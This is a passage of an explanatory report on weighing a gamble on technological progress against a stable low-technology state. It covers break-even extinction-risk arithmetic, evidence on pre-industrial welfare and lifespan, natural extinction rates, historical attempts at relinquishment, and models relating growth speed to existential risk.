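# Weighing a gamble on technological progress against a stable low-technology state

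## The choice and the sum behind it

The choice between technological progress and a stable low-technology state is a problem in ethics and decision theory. It concerns a society that can either stay indefinitely at a pre-industrial level of technology and knowledge, with modest lives and little danger, or keep advancing. Further progress may bring much better lives to many more people, but it may also kill everyone. The question is how large the chance of disaster can be before staying is the better choice.

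No society has faced the choice in such a simple form, and most writers have approached it through particular technologies. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote about "the element of wager in human action" in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, and ruled out any wager that staked humanity's existence. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, with nuclear power and genetic engineering in mind, argued in *Should We Be Very Cautious or Extremely Cautious...* (1991) that the right degree of caution depends on whether humanity's expected welfare is finite or infinite. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in an essay for *Wired* (2000), called for relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up certain technologies and lines of research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk as a distinct category in *Existential Risks* (2002) and has written about it many times since.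 The growth economist Charles Jones used his field's standard models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to calculate how much extinction risk faster growth could justify.

### Three outcomes and a probability

The society has two options but three possible outcomes, because progress can go well or badly. Let L be the value of the whole future if the society keeps to low technology, H the value if progress succeeds, and X the value if progress ends in existential catastrophe.

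Existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of what the future could have held. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper on how the pace of technology affects survival, uses almost the same definition. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) also counts permanent stagnation, Bostrom's term for survival without ever reaching advanced technology. This broader definition makes the low-technology state itself an existential catastrophe, which would decide against it before the two options are compared, so this report uses the narrower one.

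The remaining quantity is p, the probability that progress ends in catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, the confidence a reasonable person would have given the available evidence, because nobody can rerun history many times and count the disasters. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation, according to the essay in *Wired*, put the chance at three in a million. Physicists now know that it could not have happened, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had to decide based on what they knew then. Likewise, p can change when the evidence changes, even if the technology stays the same.

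Decision theorists usually start comparing a gamble with a sure thing by calculating the gamble's expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Progress succeeds with probability 1 − p and fails with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)H + pX. If the low-technology state really is stable, it is worth L.

### The break-even risk

The two options are equally good when

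(1 − p)H + pX = L.

The left side equals H − p(H − X). Solving for p gives the break-even risk, written p*:

p* = (H − L) / (H − X).

The gamble has the higher expected value if the chance of catastrophe is below p*, but above that threshold the society should remain in its stable low-technology state.

The outcomes can be placed on a line by value, with catastrophe at one end, success at the other and the low-technology state somewhere in between. The break-even risk is the share of the line that lies between the low-technology state and success. If a long future of modest lives is close to catastrophe because it realizes so little of what was possible, almost any risk is worth taking. Hardly any risk is worth taking if that future is close to success because most of what matters in life was already there before industry. Two people can agree on every fact about a technology, including its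 danger, and still disagree about the gamble because they place the low-technology state at different points on the line.

Only relative positions count. Adding the same amount to all three values leaves p* unchanged, and so does doubling them. That freedom lets a modeller put the zero point wherever it is convenient, and the usual place is catastrophe. With X = 0 the formula shrinks to

p* = 1 − L/H.

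Jones sets the utility of death at zero and points out that life must then have positive utility, or nobody would prefer it to death. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares continuing science with pausing it for a year. It also assigns zero value to everything after a civilization-ending event, but says the true value need only be very small compared with the alternatives.

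Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through the same sum using years of life instead of total value. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligent AI arrived safely and cured aging. The break-even risk of death is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The tolerable risk rises with the size of the gain, and quickly approaches 100% as the gain becomes many times larger than the status quo.

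### A standing example

The numbers that follow are invented. They are chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody should read them as a forecast.

The low-technology society has 500 million people, each with a welfare of 1 per year, and lasts for 1 million years, so its total welfare, L, is 5 × 10¹⁴. Zero on this scale is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If progress succeeds, there are 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 5 per year, also for 1 million years, so total welfare, H, is 5 × 10¹⁶. If progress leads to catastrophe, it happens immediately and total welfare is zero. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − L/H = 1 − 1/100, or 99%.

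Even at a 98% chance of extinction, the gamble would still have twice the expected value of a million safe years. This is a surprising result from assumptions that look ordinary. Most people will suspect a mistake, and there are several places to look for one.

The hundredfold advantage of success depends partly on population, because it comes from 20 times as many people who are 5 times as well off. Someone who cares how well people live, but not how many there are, would drop the factor of 20. The ratio of H to L would then fall to 5 and the break-even risk to 80%, which is lower but still a large risk to accept.

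Duration makes a much bigger difference. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed and shortens the successful future.

| How long success lasts | H | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 years | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 99% |
| 100,000 years | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 90% |
| 20,000 years | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0% |
| 1,000 years | 5 × 10¹³ | none: worse than L even if success is certain |

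If the high-technology society lasts only 10,000 years, H equals L, and no risk is worth taking. That is about twice as long as people have had writing, and the society's members are as numerous and as well off as before, but its total value is no greater than that of a small society that lasts a million years. Duration alone can therefore decide the choice, however dangerous or safe anyone believes the step to be.

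The million-year horizon is arbitrary, but changing it would alter the result only if one society then outlasted the other. Bostrom, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, considers an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people, enough for at least 10¹⁶ human lives. If both societies lasted a billion years, L and H would each grow a thousandfold and p* would remain at 99%.

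The last value to vary is X, the value of catastrophe. Delaying extinction hardly changes the break-even risk, p*, because a century of success beforehand would add only 5 × 10¹² to X, a hundredth of L. But on some theories of value, as Bostrom notes before setting the possibility aside, some states are much worse than nonexistence. A future full of lives in such states would make X negative, which increases H − X, leaves H − L unchanged, and so lowers p*. If the catastrophe were as bad as success is good, X would be −5 × 10¹⁶ and p* would drop from 99% to 49.5%. If it were ten times as bad, p* would be 9%.

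Few people think every failure would be of this kind. When catastrophes differ, X is their average badness, weighted by how likely each would be if progress failed. Suppose 1 failure in 100 is ten times as bad as success is good, and the other 99 are plain extinction. The average is then a tenth as bad as success is good, and p* is 90%. This small share of very bad failures lowers the tolerable risk by nine percentage points, but does not by itself overturn the result.

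### Risk per year and risk per step

How long a future lasts depends on its hazard rate, the probability per year of a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), and the average wait until catastrophe is 1/h years. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year when it worked out how much to discount the future. Bostrom points out that this adds up to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century.

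At that rate of 0.1% a year, the technologically advanced society in the standing example would last 1,000 years on average, and the low-technology state would be the better choice even if reaching success carried no risk. At a tenth of that rate, 1 in 10,000 a year, the advanced society would last 10,000 years on average and the break-even risk would be zero. The Stern figure was an assumption for discounting, and no one offered it as an estimate for a mature technological civilization. But the calculation shows that a danger too small for anyone to notice in a lifetime is enough to remove the whole case for the gamble if it never goes away.

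Natural dangers also pose a risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that this risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. At exactly that rate, the low-technology society would have a 32% chance of lasting its full million years, and its average duration would be about 594,000 years. p* would rise from 99% to 99.4% if success eliminated natural dangers, for instance by deflecting asteroids, but would stay at 99% if both societies faced them equally.

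These are examples of state risk, which continues for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk is the one-off risk of developing a new technology, and it ends once the society has survived the step. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction to Bostrom and uses asteroids to explain it. A large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which to be hit. Total transition risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes.

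In the break-even formula, p is the transition risk. L and H already include state risk, which shortens the futures being valued. Progress usually takes many steps, so p has to cover all of them. Ten steps that each carry a 5% chance of catastrophe give a total risk of about 40%.

The safety of the low-technology option depends largely on whether most of the risk comes from new discoveries or from existing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if all the danger comes from new discoveries, complete stagnation is the safest path. But if a society's existing technology carries some danger every year, however slight, stopping there makes catastrophe certain eventually. In 2025 Trammell and Aschenbrenner observed that the literature on the trade-off has often treated stagnation as perfectly safe. The running example also makes this assumption, which favors the low-technology option.

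A society that will certainly die out some day may still have a great deal to lose by dying out now. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that a society with a constant background risk should eventually gamble on a superintelligent system, however dangerous, because otherwise extinction is guaranteed. This follows in his model because he assumes the successful future is so valuable that nothing before it counts, which makes extinction next year and extinction in a million years equally bad. In the standing example, however, those million years are the whole of L.

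We need better numbers than invented ones to make the real choice. We can start with what life in the low-technology state would be like and whether it could last. Next, we need to estimate how progress affects the risk of extinction and decide whether a very long run of poor lives adds up to a great good. With those values, we can calculate the highest risk worth accepting, first for the sake of higher living standards and then for the sake of people now alive. A society might also wait and go ahead later, so we need to distinguish a permanent halt from a delay. Then we need to choose a rule for risking everything, consider who may take such a risk on behalf of everyone else, and check the verdict for bias.

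## Describing the low-technology state

The value of staying in the low-technology state, L, is the number of people alive at a time multiplied by their welfare per year and the number of years their society lasts. The running example set these at 500 million people, a welfare of 1 and a million years. Historians, anthropologists and biologists have evidence on each of these numbers. Multiplying them assumes that the society stays as it is for the whole period, which is a strong assumption over a million years.

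### Income and population

"Pre-industrial" covers both foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, and farmers. In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) estimates that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC, despite thousands of years of farming, cities and inventions. He attributes this to a mechanism that the English clergyman Thomas Malthus described in 1798.

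Clark's chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* builds the mechanism from three assumptions: the birth rate rises with income, the death rate falls with income, and income per person falls as population grows. The last holds because the amount of land is fixed. One farmer with fifty acres can let cattle roam and live well. Extra workers can milk cows, plough fields and weed gardens, so the land yields more in total, but each adds less than the one before.

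If the birth rate at income y is b(y) and the death rate is d(y), population grows at the rate b(y) − d(y). Births equal deaths at one level of income, y*, which economists call the subsistence income. Population grows when income is above y*, which pushes income down, and shrinks when income is below y*, which lets income recover. Income therefore returns to y* from any starting level.

Technology does not affect long-run income, y*, which depends only on births and deaths. A better plough raises income at first, but more children then survive, and the population grows until income returns to its original level. The lasting effect is a larger population. Clark puts world population at about 100,000 in 130,000 BC and 770 million in 1800. That growth required an average of only 2.005 surviving children per woman.

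Subsistence income here means the income at which population is stable, which can be well above what people need to avoid starvation. England's population was stable around both 1400 and 1650, yet an unskilled farm worker's daily wage could buy eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds a day were enough to keep him fit for work. The subsistence level depends on local customs and diseases. Clark points out that anything that raised the death rate, such as war or filthy streets, made the survivors richer, while clean water and public granaries made people poorer.

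In a population of stable size, life expectancy at birth is 1 divided by the birth rate. Thirty-three births a year per thousand people mean a life expectancy of 30 years, and twenty mean 50. People in a low-technology society can therefore live longer and more comfortably if the society has fewer births, and it has to keep births low for as long as it lasts.

Life near the bottom of such a society could be hard even in a rich country. An English farm laborer in 1810 earned £36 or less for about 300 days of work a year. According to Clark, his family of five or six lived in two rooms, ate bread with a little cheese and bacon fat, and went to bed at dark because candles cost too much.

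Other economic historians think this picture is too bleak. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, takes about $400 a year, in 1990 prices, as a bare subsistence income. Even cautious estimates put average income in the Roman era at more than twice that level, and income in England in 1688 was about three and a half times subsistence. Persson also objects that people plan ahead, unlike the plants and animals to which Clark compares them. Couples in western Europe considered their economic prospects when deciding whether and when to marry, and a family with money to spare might spend it on the children it already had instead of having more.

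Statistical studies have also found that the pull toward subsistence was weak. The economist Deseau notes that in studies mainly of England, a shock to income typically takes about a century to fade by half. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, conclude that the pull was weak enough for English wages to stay away from subsistence for long periods.

These findings matter more for the history of England than for a society whose technology has stopped improving for good. Persson and a colleague built a model in which income stays above subsistence indefinitely, but only because continual improvements in technology offset the effect of a growing population. Without those improvements, the model reduces to Malthus's. A century is also short compared with a million years. If half of any gain disappears each century, a 20% rise in income shrinks to about 0.02% after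 a thousand years. Persson's point that subsistence can be comfortable if families limit births still applies, and Clark agrees that every pre-industrial society with good enough records limited births in some way.

Technology therefore determines how many people a static society can support, and the customs around birth and death determine how well they live. The 500 million people in the standing example have to be farmers. Persson gives a world population of about 8 million around the time farming began. A world of foragers would presumably be about that size, so any evidence that foragers lived well applies to a very small society. With 8 million people instead of 500 million, L falls from 5 × 10¹⁴ to 8 × 10¹², and the break-even risk rises from 99% to 99.98%.

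### Death in childhood

The clearest difference between low-technology and modern life is a child's chance of surviving to adulthood. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, collected the best available records of deaths in small societies with little or no access to modern medicine. In their five hunter-gatherer groups, an average of 57% of children reached age 15. Life expectancy at birth ranged from 21 to 37 years.

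These average lifespans are low because so many children died. A forager who reached 45 could expect to live about 20 more years, and the most common age of death for adults was about 72.

Farming and writing did little to improve survival. In Sweden in the 1750s, 60% of children reached 15 and life expectancy was 34, both close to the figures for the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania. Volk and Atkinson compared 20 samples from hunter-gatherers with 43 from historical societies in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (2013). They estimate that about 27% of infants died in their first year and about 47.5% of children died before puberty. About 4% of children worldwide now die in childhood, according to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), and in several countries the figure is about 0.3%.

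The estimates for the distant past could be too high or too low. Recent foragers often live on poor land that nobody else wanted, so their ancestors may have done better. But many past societies kept no record of babies who died soon after birth, and small bones decay quickly, so Volk and Atkinson think their historical figures are more likely too low than too high. The level of violence is also uncertain. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, a study of a Venezuelan people with many killings, raises the possibility that Stone Age death rates were closer to the Hiwi's than to the lower rates usually cited.

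The formula for L counts years of life, and a child's death doesn't lower that count if another child is born, because the number of people alive stays the same. With 500 million people and a life expectancy of 30, the society has nearly 17 million births a year. Over a million years that makes about 17 trillion people, and at Volk and Atkinson's rate about 8 trillion of them die before puberty. If life expectancy doubled and births halved, L would change only if the welfare of an average year changed too. So the figure of 1 per year has to include the illness of the children who die and the grief of nearly every family. A later section discusses whether so many short lives add up to a great good, which is a question for population ethics.

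### The original affluent society

Some anthropologists would set the figure for foragers higher. In *The Original Affluent Society*, Sahlins challenged the view that people without farms or machines lived in constant want. He defined an affluent society as one in which people can easily satisfy their material wants, "either by producing much or desiring little." Foragers did so by desiring little. They owned few things because they moved often, and they did not want more.

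Fieldwork on working hours supported him. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported that the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa, needed only 12 to 19 hours a week to feed themselves. Researchers in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, had found something similar. *How Much Is Enough* (1985), a later paper on foragers' work, traces how Lee's figure became part of the standard view of foraging life.

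Lee's count left out the time people spent preparing food, such as butchering animals, cracking nuts and keeping a fire going. Adding food processing and cooking brings the week to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women, according to the encyclopedia entry *original affluent society (Marshall Sahlins, 1966)* (2022). That is roughly a modern working week, although most people now also cook and clean after work. The anthropologist David Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* questions the evidence on work and food, and what Sahlins meant by affluence. People may want little because they are content or because they have learned not to hope for more.

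Cold Takes' *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times* compares pre-farming life with life in today's rich countries. Foragers were shorter, a sign of poorer childhood nutrition, and had worse health and more violent deaths. The post found no good evidence either way on mental health. Clark reports that people in the Neolithic, the late Stone Age, were taller than people in 1800. Both can be right, because Clark compares early societies with later pre-industrial ones. Whether farming was a mistake is a separate question. For L, the dispute over Sahlins suggests that foragers had a reasonable working week and a terrible rate of child death, but it doesn't settle how they felt about their lives.

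### Asking people how satisfied they are

Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, used 2,966 interviews from 19 sites in 18 countries. The communities, which included Tuareg in Algeria, Mapuche-Pehuenche in Chile and Tsimane' in Bolivia, all depended heavily on farming, fishing, herding or foraging. At each site a researcher chose three to five typical villages, drew households at random from a local census, and interviewed one or two household heads in the local language. One of the questions was how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10.

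The average across sites was 6.8. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala. Only 64% of households had received any cash during the study, so Galbraith and colleagues estimated incomes from the market value of what people owned. At most sites the estimate was below $1,000 a year per person.

The usual international data show a very different pattern. In the Gallup World Poll, which covers most countries, no country with an average income below $4,500 scored above 5.5 for life satisfaction in 2022, and only countries above $40,000 scored more than 7. If Galbraith and colleagues are right, people can be about as satisfied as those in the richest nations with far less wealth.

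Part of the gap comes from the wording of the survey questions. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and the best possible life, which may make them think about money. Scores in the same countries have been higher when other surveys asked about satisfaction, by an average of one point in the latest round. Taking a point off 6.8 leaves 5.8, which is still above the score of every poor country in the Gallup data, though the wording may make a larger difference at low incomes.

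Galbraith and colleagues also checked whether their methods had raised the scores. Some interviewers had used a drawn line instead of numbers, and some had explained the question or given examples. None of these variations made a statistically significant difference. However, the four sites where interviewers gave examples averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 at the other fifteen, and a real effect would be hard to detect with so few sites.

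The differences between regions are harder to explain. All five sites that averaged 8 or more are in Latin America, and all six sites in sub-Saharan Africa averaged below 6. Poverty may account for some of this, because most of the African sites were among the poorest. But the village people lived in explained far more of the variation between individuals than their household's wealth did. The cause could be something valuable in village life, such as trust and family ties, or local habits in answering such questions, and the survey cannot separate the two.

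None of these communities is in the low-technology state, which is a bigger problem for estimating L. The researchers measured wealth by listing household goods, including mobile phones, motorbikes, refrigerators and shotguns. The respondents live in modern countries, where even the highest national rate of child death, 15% in Niger, is about a third of the historical norm. They were also household heads, and no survey can include the children who died, who would be nearly half of everyone born in a real pre-industrial society.

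Earlier fieldwork had similar results and has the same limits. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* lists studies that found high well-being among Inuit, Maasai and Amish communities, with the most traditional Maasai group the most satisfied. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the closest of these to a society that has chosen to stop technological progress because they deliberately restrict their use of technology, but they also have hospitals nearby and a national army to protect them.

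Still, suppose the surveys are accurate and apply to the low-technology state. Suppose also that success would bring everyone a perfect 10, and that a 0 means a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If life after success is worth 5 per year, life in the low-technology state is then worth 3.4 per year, rather than the 1 assumed in the running example. L rises to 1.7 × 10¹⁵, and the break-even risk falls from 99% to 96.6%. For someone who cares how well people live but not how many there are, the break-even risk falls from 80% to 32%.

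The last assumption is doubtful, because people who answer 2 or 3 may well find their lives worse than nothing. If the neutral point is 5, the low-technology life is worth 1.8 on a scale where success is worth 5, and the break-even risk for someone who ignores numbers is 64%. A satisfaction survey can show that people in simple societies are often content, but without a known zero point it cannot give the ratio required for the calculation.

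### How long nature would leave it alone

The duration of a low-technology state is easier to estimate because humanity has already spent a long time in one. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to estimate how high the rate of extinction from natural causes could be. If the rate were high, humanity would be unlikely to have survived this long, so the longer the record, the lower the rate probably is.

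Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each possible extinction rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year, and ask how much less likely it makes humanity's survival so far. Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, surviving that long would be only a millionth as likely as at the very low rate, so the researchers are nearly certain that the true rate is below 1 in 14,000.

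They get a tighter limit from the same fossils by accepting weaker evidence. At an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would be a tenth as likely to survive 200,000 years as at the very low rate. Higher rates are therefore doubtful, but something with a 10% chance is not very surprising. Their lowest figure, 1 in 870,000, uses the same one-tenth standard and is ten times lower only because it counts survival from about 2 million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared.

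It also assumes that modern humans face the same risk as the whole line of their ancestors. A genus can survive while species within it die out, as the Neanderthals did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore check their limits against other species. After correcting for gaps in the fossil record, they find that the median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years. If the risk was constant, that implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 1.4 million a year, slightly below their lowest limit. Estimates for mammals vary widely but are also consistent with the limits, and mass extinctions have occurred only about once every 30 million years.

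The survival record may be biased, because only a species that has survived long enough to invent science can do this calculation, and it will always find a long history of survival behind it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models, and in the simplest one the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. If science could have arisen early by luck, most observers in a dangerous world would have short histories, so our long history still counts as evidence. The bias becomes serious only if science had almost no chance of arising before nearly 200,000 years had passed. The researchers find this implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe.

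The table treats each limit as the actual rate and applies it to the running example. The last column assumes that a successful high-technology society would remove all natural dangers.

| Natural extinction rate per year | Record and standard of evidence | Average duration within the million years | L | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original example) | – | 1,000,000 years | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 99% |
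| 1 in 870,000 | 2 million years of *Homo*, one-tenth | 594,000 years | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 99.4% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 200,000 years of modern humans, one-tenth | 87,000 years | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 99.9% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 200,000 years of modern humans, one-millionth | 14,000 years | 7.0 × 10¹² | 99.99% |

L falls by a factor of about 70 from the top row to the bottom, but the break-even risk barely changes because L is only a hundredth of H even in the top row. Natural danger matters more to someone who ignores population size. Their break-even risk rises from 80% with no natural danger to 88% at 1 in 870,000 and 98% at 1 in 87,000.

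The limits are upper bounds on the risk, and the true rate could be far lower. The values of L are therefore lower bounds, and the bottom row is close to a worst case. Five hundred million farmers spread over every continent should be harder to wipe out than the small bands who survived the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, the largest eruption of the last 2 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also note that a wide range, a large population and a varied diet tend to protect a species. The limits exclude dangers that humans create, which is a reason to apply them to a pre-industrial society and not to one that halts at today's level of technology.

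The Sun is slowly growing brighter, which will eventually leave too little carbon dioxide in the air for plants or make the surface too hot for them. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting, in *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (1992), estimated that plant life could last another 900 million to 1.5 billion years. A low-technology society would be very unlikely to last that long, since it would survive less than a million years on average even at an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. If a society whose gamble on technology succeeded could remove natural dangers and last a billion years, the break-even risk in the standing example would be about 99.999%.

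### Whether it could stay as it is

The low-technology state could end through invention as well as extinction. Technology advanced slowly even before 1800. Clark puts the rate at well below 0.1% a year, but even 0.01% a year would double a society's technical ability about every 7,000 years, or more than 140 times in a million years. Progress does sometimes stop by itself. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1600, but growth began after 1600 without anyone having decided that it should. A society that means to stay at low technology has to prevent such growth, which takes some form of relinquishment.

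The best-known argument for relinquishment is Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but these newer technologies might need only knowledge, and their products might copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do unlimited damage. Joy saw no reliable defense and concluded that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

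Joy thought this could work because governments had done something similar with biological weapons. The United States gave them up, and an international treaty banning them followed. He accepted that checking compliance would be hard and require inspection on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct and refuse to work on the worst technologies.

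Joy wanted to remove a few branches of research and keep the rest, not return to pre-industrial life. *Suggested Solutions*, a Stanford web page on the debate, distinguishes his position from abandoning modern technology altogether. It also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's objection that giving up technology in general would require a totalitarian system, which would itself use technology to keep everyone else from having any.

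Kurzweil's objection applies more strongly to the low-technology state than to Joy's plan. Joy's inspectors would have computers, satellites and laboratories, while a pre-industrial government would have messengers on horseback and could not search every workshop on Earth. If the government kept advanced tools for its own use, the society would not be at low technology, and the people who controlled the tools would have every reason to improve them. Custom or religion could instead keep people from wanting to invent anything. That would need no police, but the custom would have to hold in every region for some 30,000 generations.

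A low-technology state also has to hold everywhere at once, because if one region resumes progress, the others may have to follow it or live at its mercy. When an English ship reached Tahiti in 1767, the islanders had no metal, and in Clark's account a three-inch nail could at first buy a 20-pound pig. Other meetings between unequal societies went much worse. Gurven and Kaplan cite a count of 105 isolated indigenous groups in Brazil in 1900, of which 33 were extinct by 1957. About 40% of the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, died within a decade of contact, mostly from disease.

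People who think a society can give up a technology often point to Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers and armies were winning battles with them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then deliberately went back to the sword, which he took as proof that people can choose which technologies to keep. After uniting the country under its rule in the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa family concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required a license for every order, and bought fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought this was possible because Japan was hard to invade and so could manage with weaker weapons. He also credited the large warrior class, which disliked a weapon any peasant could fire, and the sword's symbolic value, which the gun lacked.

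Historians have challenged much of this story. Tsukamoto Manabu, in work from the 1980s, and David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that guns remained common in the countryside. Farmers used them to hunt and to drive boar and deer from their crops, and officials registered and licensed them as tools. Lords also kept guns in their armories. On this account, the Japanese never gave up guns, but they stopped fighting wars, so demand for new weapons fell and there was little reason to improve the old ones.

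The critics have the better case, because a country full of licensed guns has not given them up. In their account, guns changed little for two centuries because peace and regulation removed the reasons to develop them. A low-technology state would need something closer to this than to an outright ban. Japan also had unusual advantages, as an island country under one dominant government that tightly restricted foreign contact. Even so, the arrangement depended on other countries leaving Japan alone. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports, and within a generation it was industrializing rapidly.

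About 250 years passed between the first controls and the warships. To have even odds of staying at low technology for a million years, a society would have to keep the yearly chance of a breakdown below about 1 in 1.4 million. Its ban on progress would have to be about as unlikely to fail in a given year as a typical human-like species is to go extinct. If the yearly chance were 1 in 250, the low-technology period would last 250 years on average and contribute only 1.25 × 10¹¹ to L, less than a thousandth of the figure in the standing example. The people living at the end of it would still face the gamble.

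## Estimating what progress does to the risk of extinction

In the standing example, a society that is sure to survive the journey does better than the low-technology state only if its hazard rate afterwards is below about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the journey carries a risk p, the later hazard has to be below (1 − p)/10,000, or 1 in 20,000 when p is 50%. For someone who cares how well people live but not how many there are, the hazard would have to be below about 1 in 200,000.

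A society considering the gamble therefore has to judge whether technology raises the risk of extinction permanently or only for a time, before making society safe. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit both hoped that safety would come eventually. Their view is now called the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high for a limited period and then falls to a very low level.

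### Moving faster along a fixed path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the most careful treatment of the question. In their simplest model, technology is a single number, A, that rises without limit, and each level of technology has its own hazard rate, h(A). A level can include dangers, such as the ability to engineer a virus, and protections, such as the ability to detect a new disease quickly. The hazard rate is the risk that remains after accounting for the protections.

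Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, R, and the probability of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is

S = e^(−R).

A cumulative risk of 0.1 means a 90% chance of survival, and a cumulative risk of 1 means 37%. If the yearly risk never falls toward zero, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The same is true if the yearly risk falls toward zero too slowly.

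The next step is to add up the risk level by level instead of year by year. If technology passes level A at speed v(A), the time spent near that level is proportional to 1/v(A), so

R = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA.

Suppose a stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and takes a century to pass through. It adds 0.1 to the cumulative risk, R. A society that moves twice as fast passes through it in 50 years, so the stage adds only 0.05. The same holds for every other stage, so moving faster can never raise R. If R was infinite, a temporary speedup leaves it infinite, but a permanent one may make it finite.

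People living through the acceleration might not believe this, because their yearly risk would climb sooner than it otherwise would have. They would have good reason to be frightened, but they would also get past the dangerous levels of risk sooner.

Halting progress means staying at one level of technology and facing the same yearly risk forever, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If that risk is 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000.

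Returning to an earlier level of technology would not reduce the risk of extinction for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard was probably much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialization and biological dangers of the past century again. If a century like that carries a 5% risk of extinction, 14 such centuries in a row carry a risk of about 50%.

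In the abstract of the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk "is typically positive and may easily be high." Some readers have taken this as a general case for faster growth. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an issue of a business newsletter, tells executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the mathematical result assumes that a risky technology already exists, and that condition matters a great deal for a society that has not yet begun to develop one.

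### Stopping before the danger begins

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that every level of technology has some man-made hazard. This is easy to accept for a world with nuclear weapons, but it is much harder to think of anything a world of farmers could build, by accident or on purpose, that would kill everyone.

Suppose the man-made hazard in the low-technology state is 1 in 100 million a year. A man-made catastrophe is still certain eventually, but the average wait is 100 million years, and the chance of one within the million years of the standing example is 1%. Natural extinction would probably come first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves acknowledge that the hazard of stagnating at a low enough level of technology may be arbitrarily low, and the expected wait arbitrarily long.

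Their result also compares different speeds along the same path. Every society in the comparison eventually passes through the same dangerous levels, and speed changes only how long it spends there. A society that stays at a pre-industrial level never reaches them. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* describes growth from a low starting risk as "climbing the risk mountain" and suggests that stagnation might be better if the peak is high enough.

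So the argument is much stronger against stopping halfway. A society that halted at a comfortable modern level, with antibiotics and plentiful food, would still have nuclear weapons, or at least the knowledge of how to make them, and would face that hazard every year. The argument also applies to a low-technology state that cannot last, because when its ban on progress fails, the society has to go through the risks of progress from the beginning, much like the people sent back to 1924.

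### When speed makes things worse

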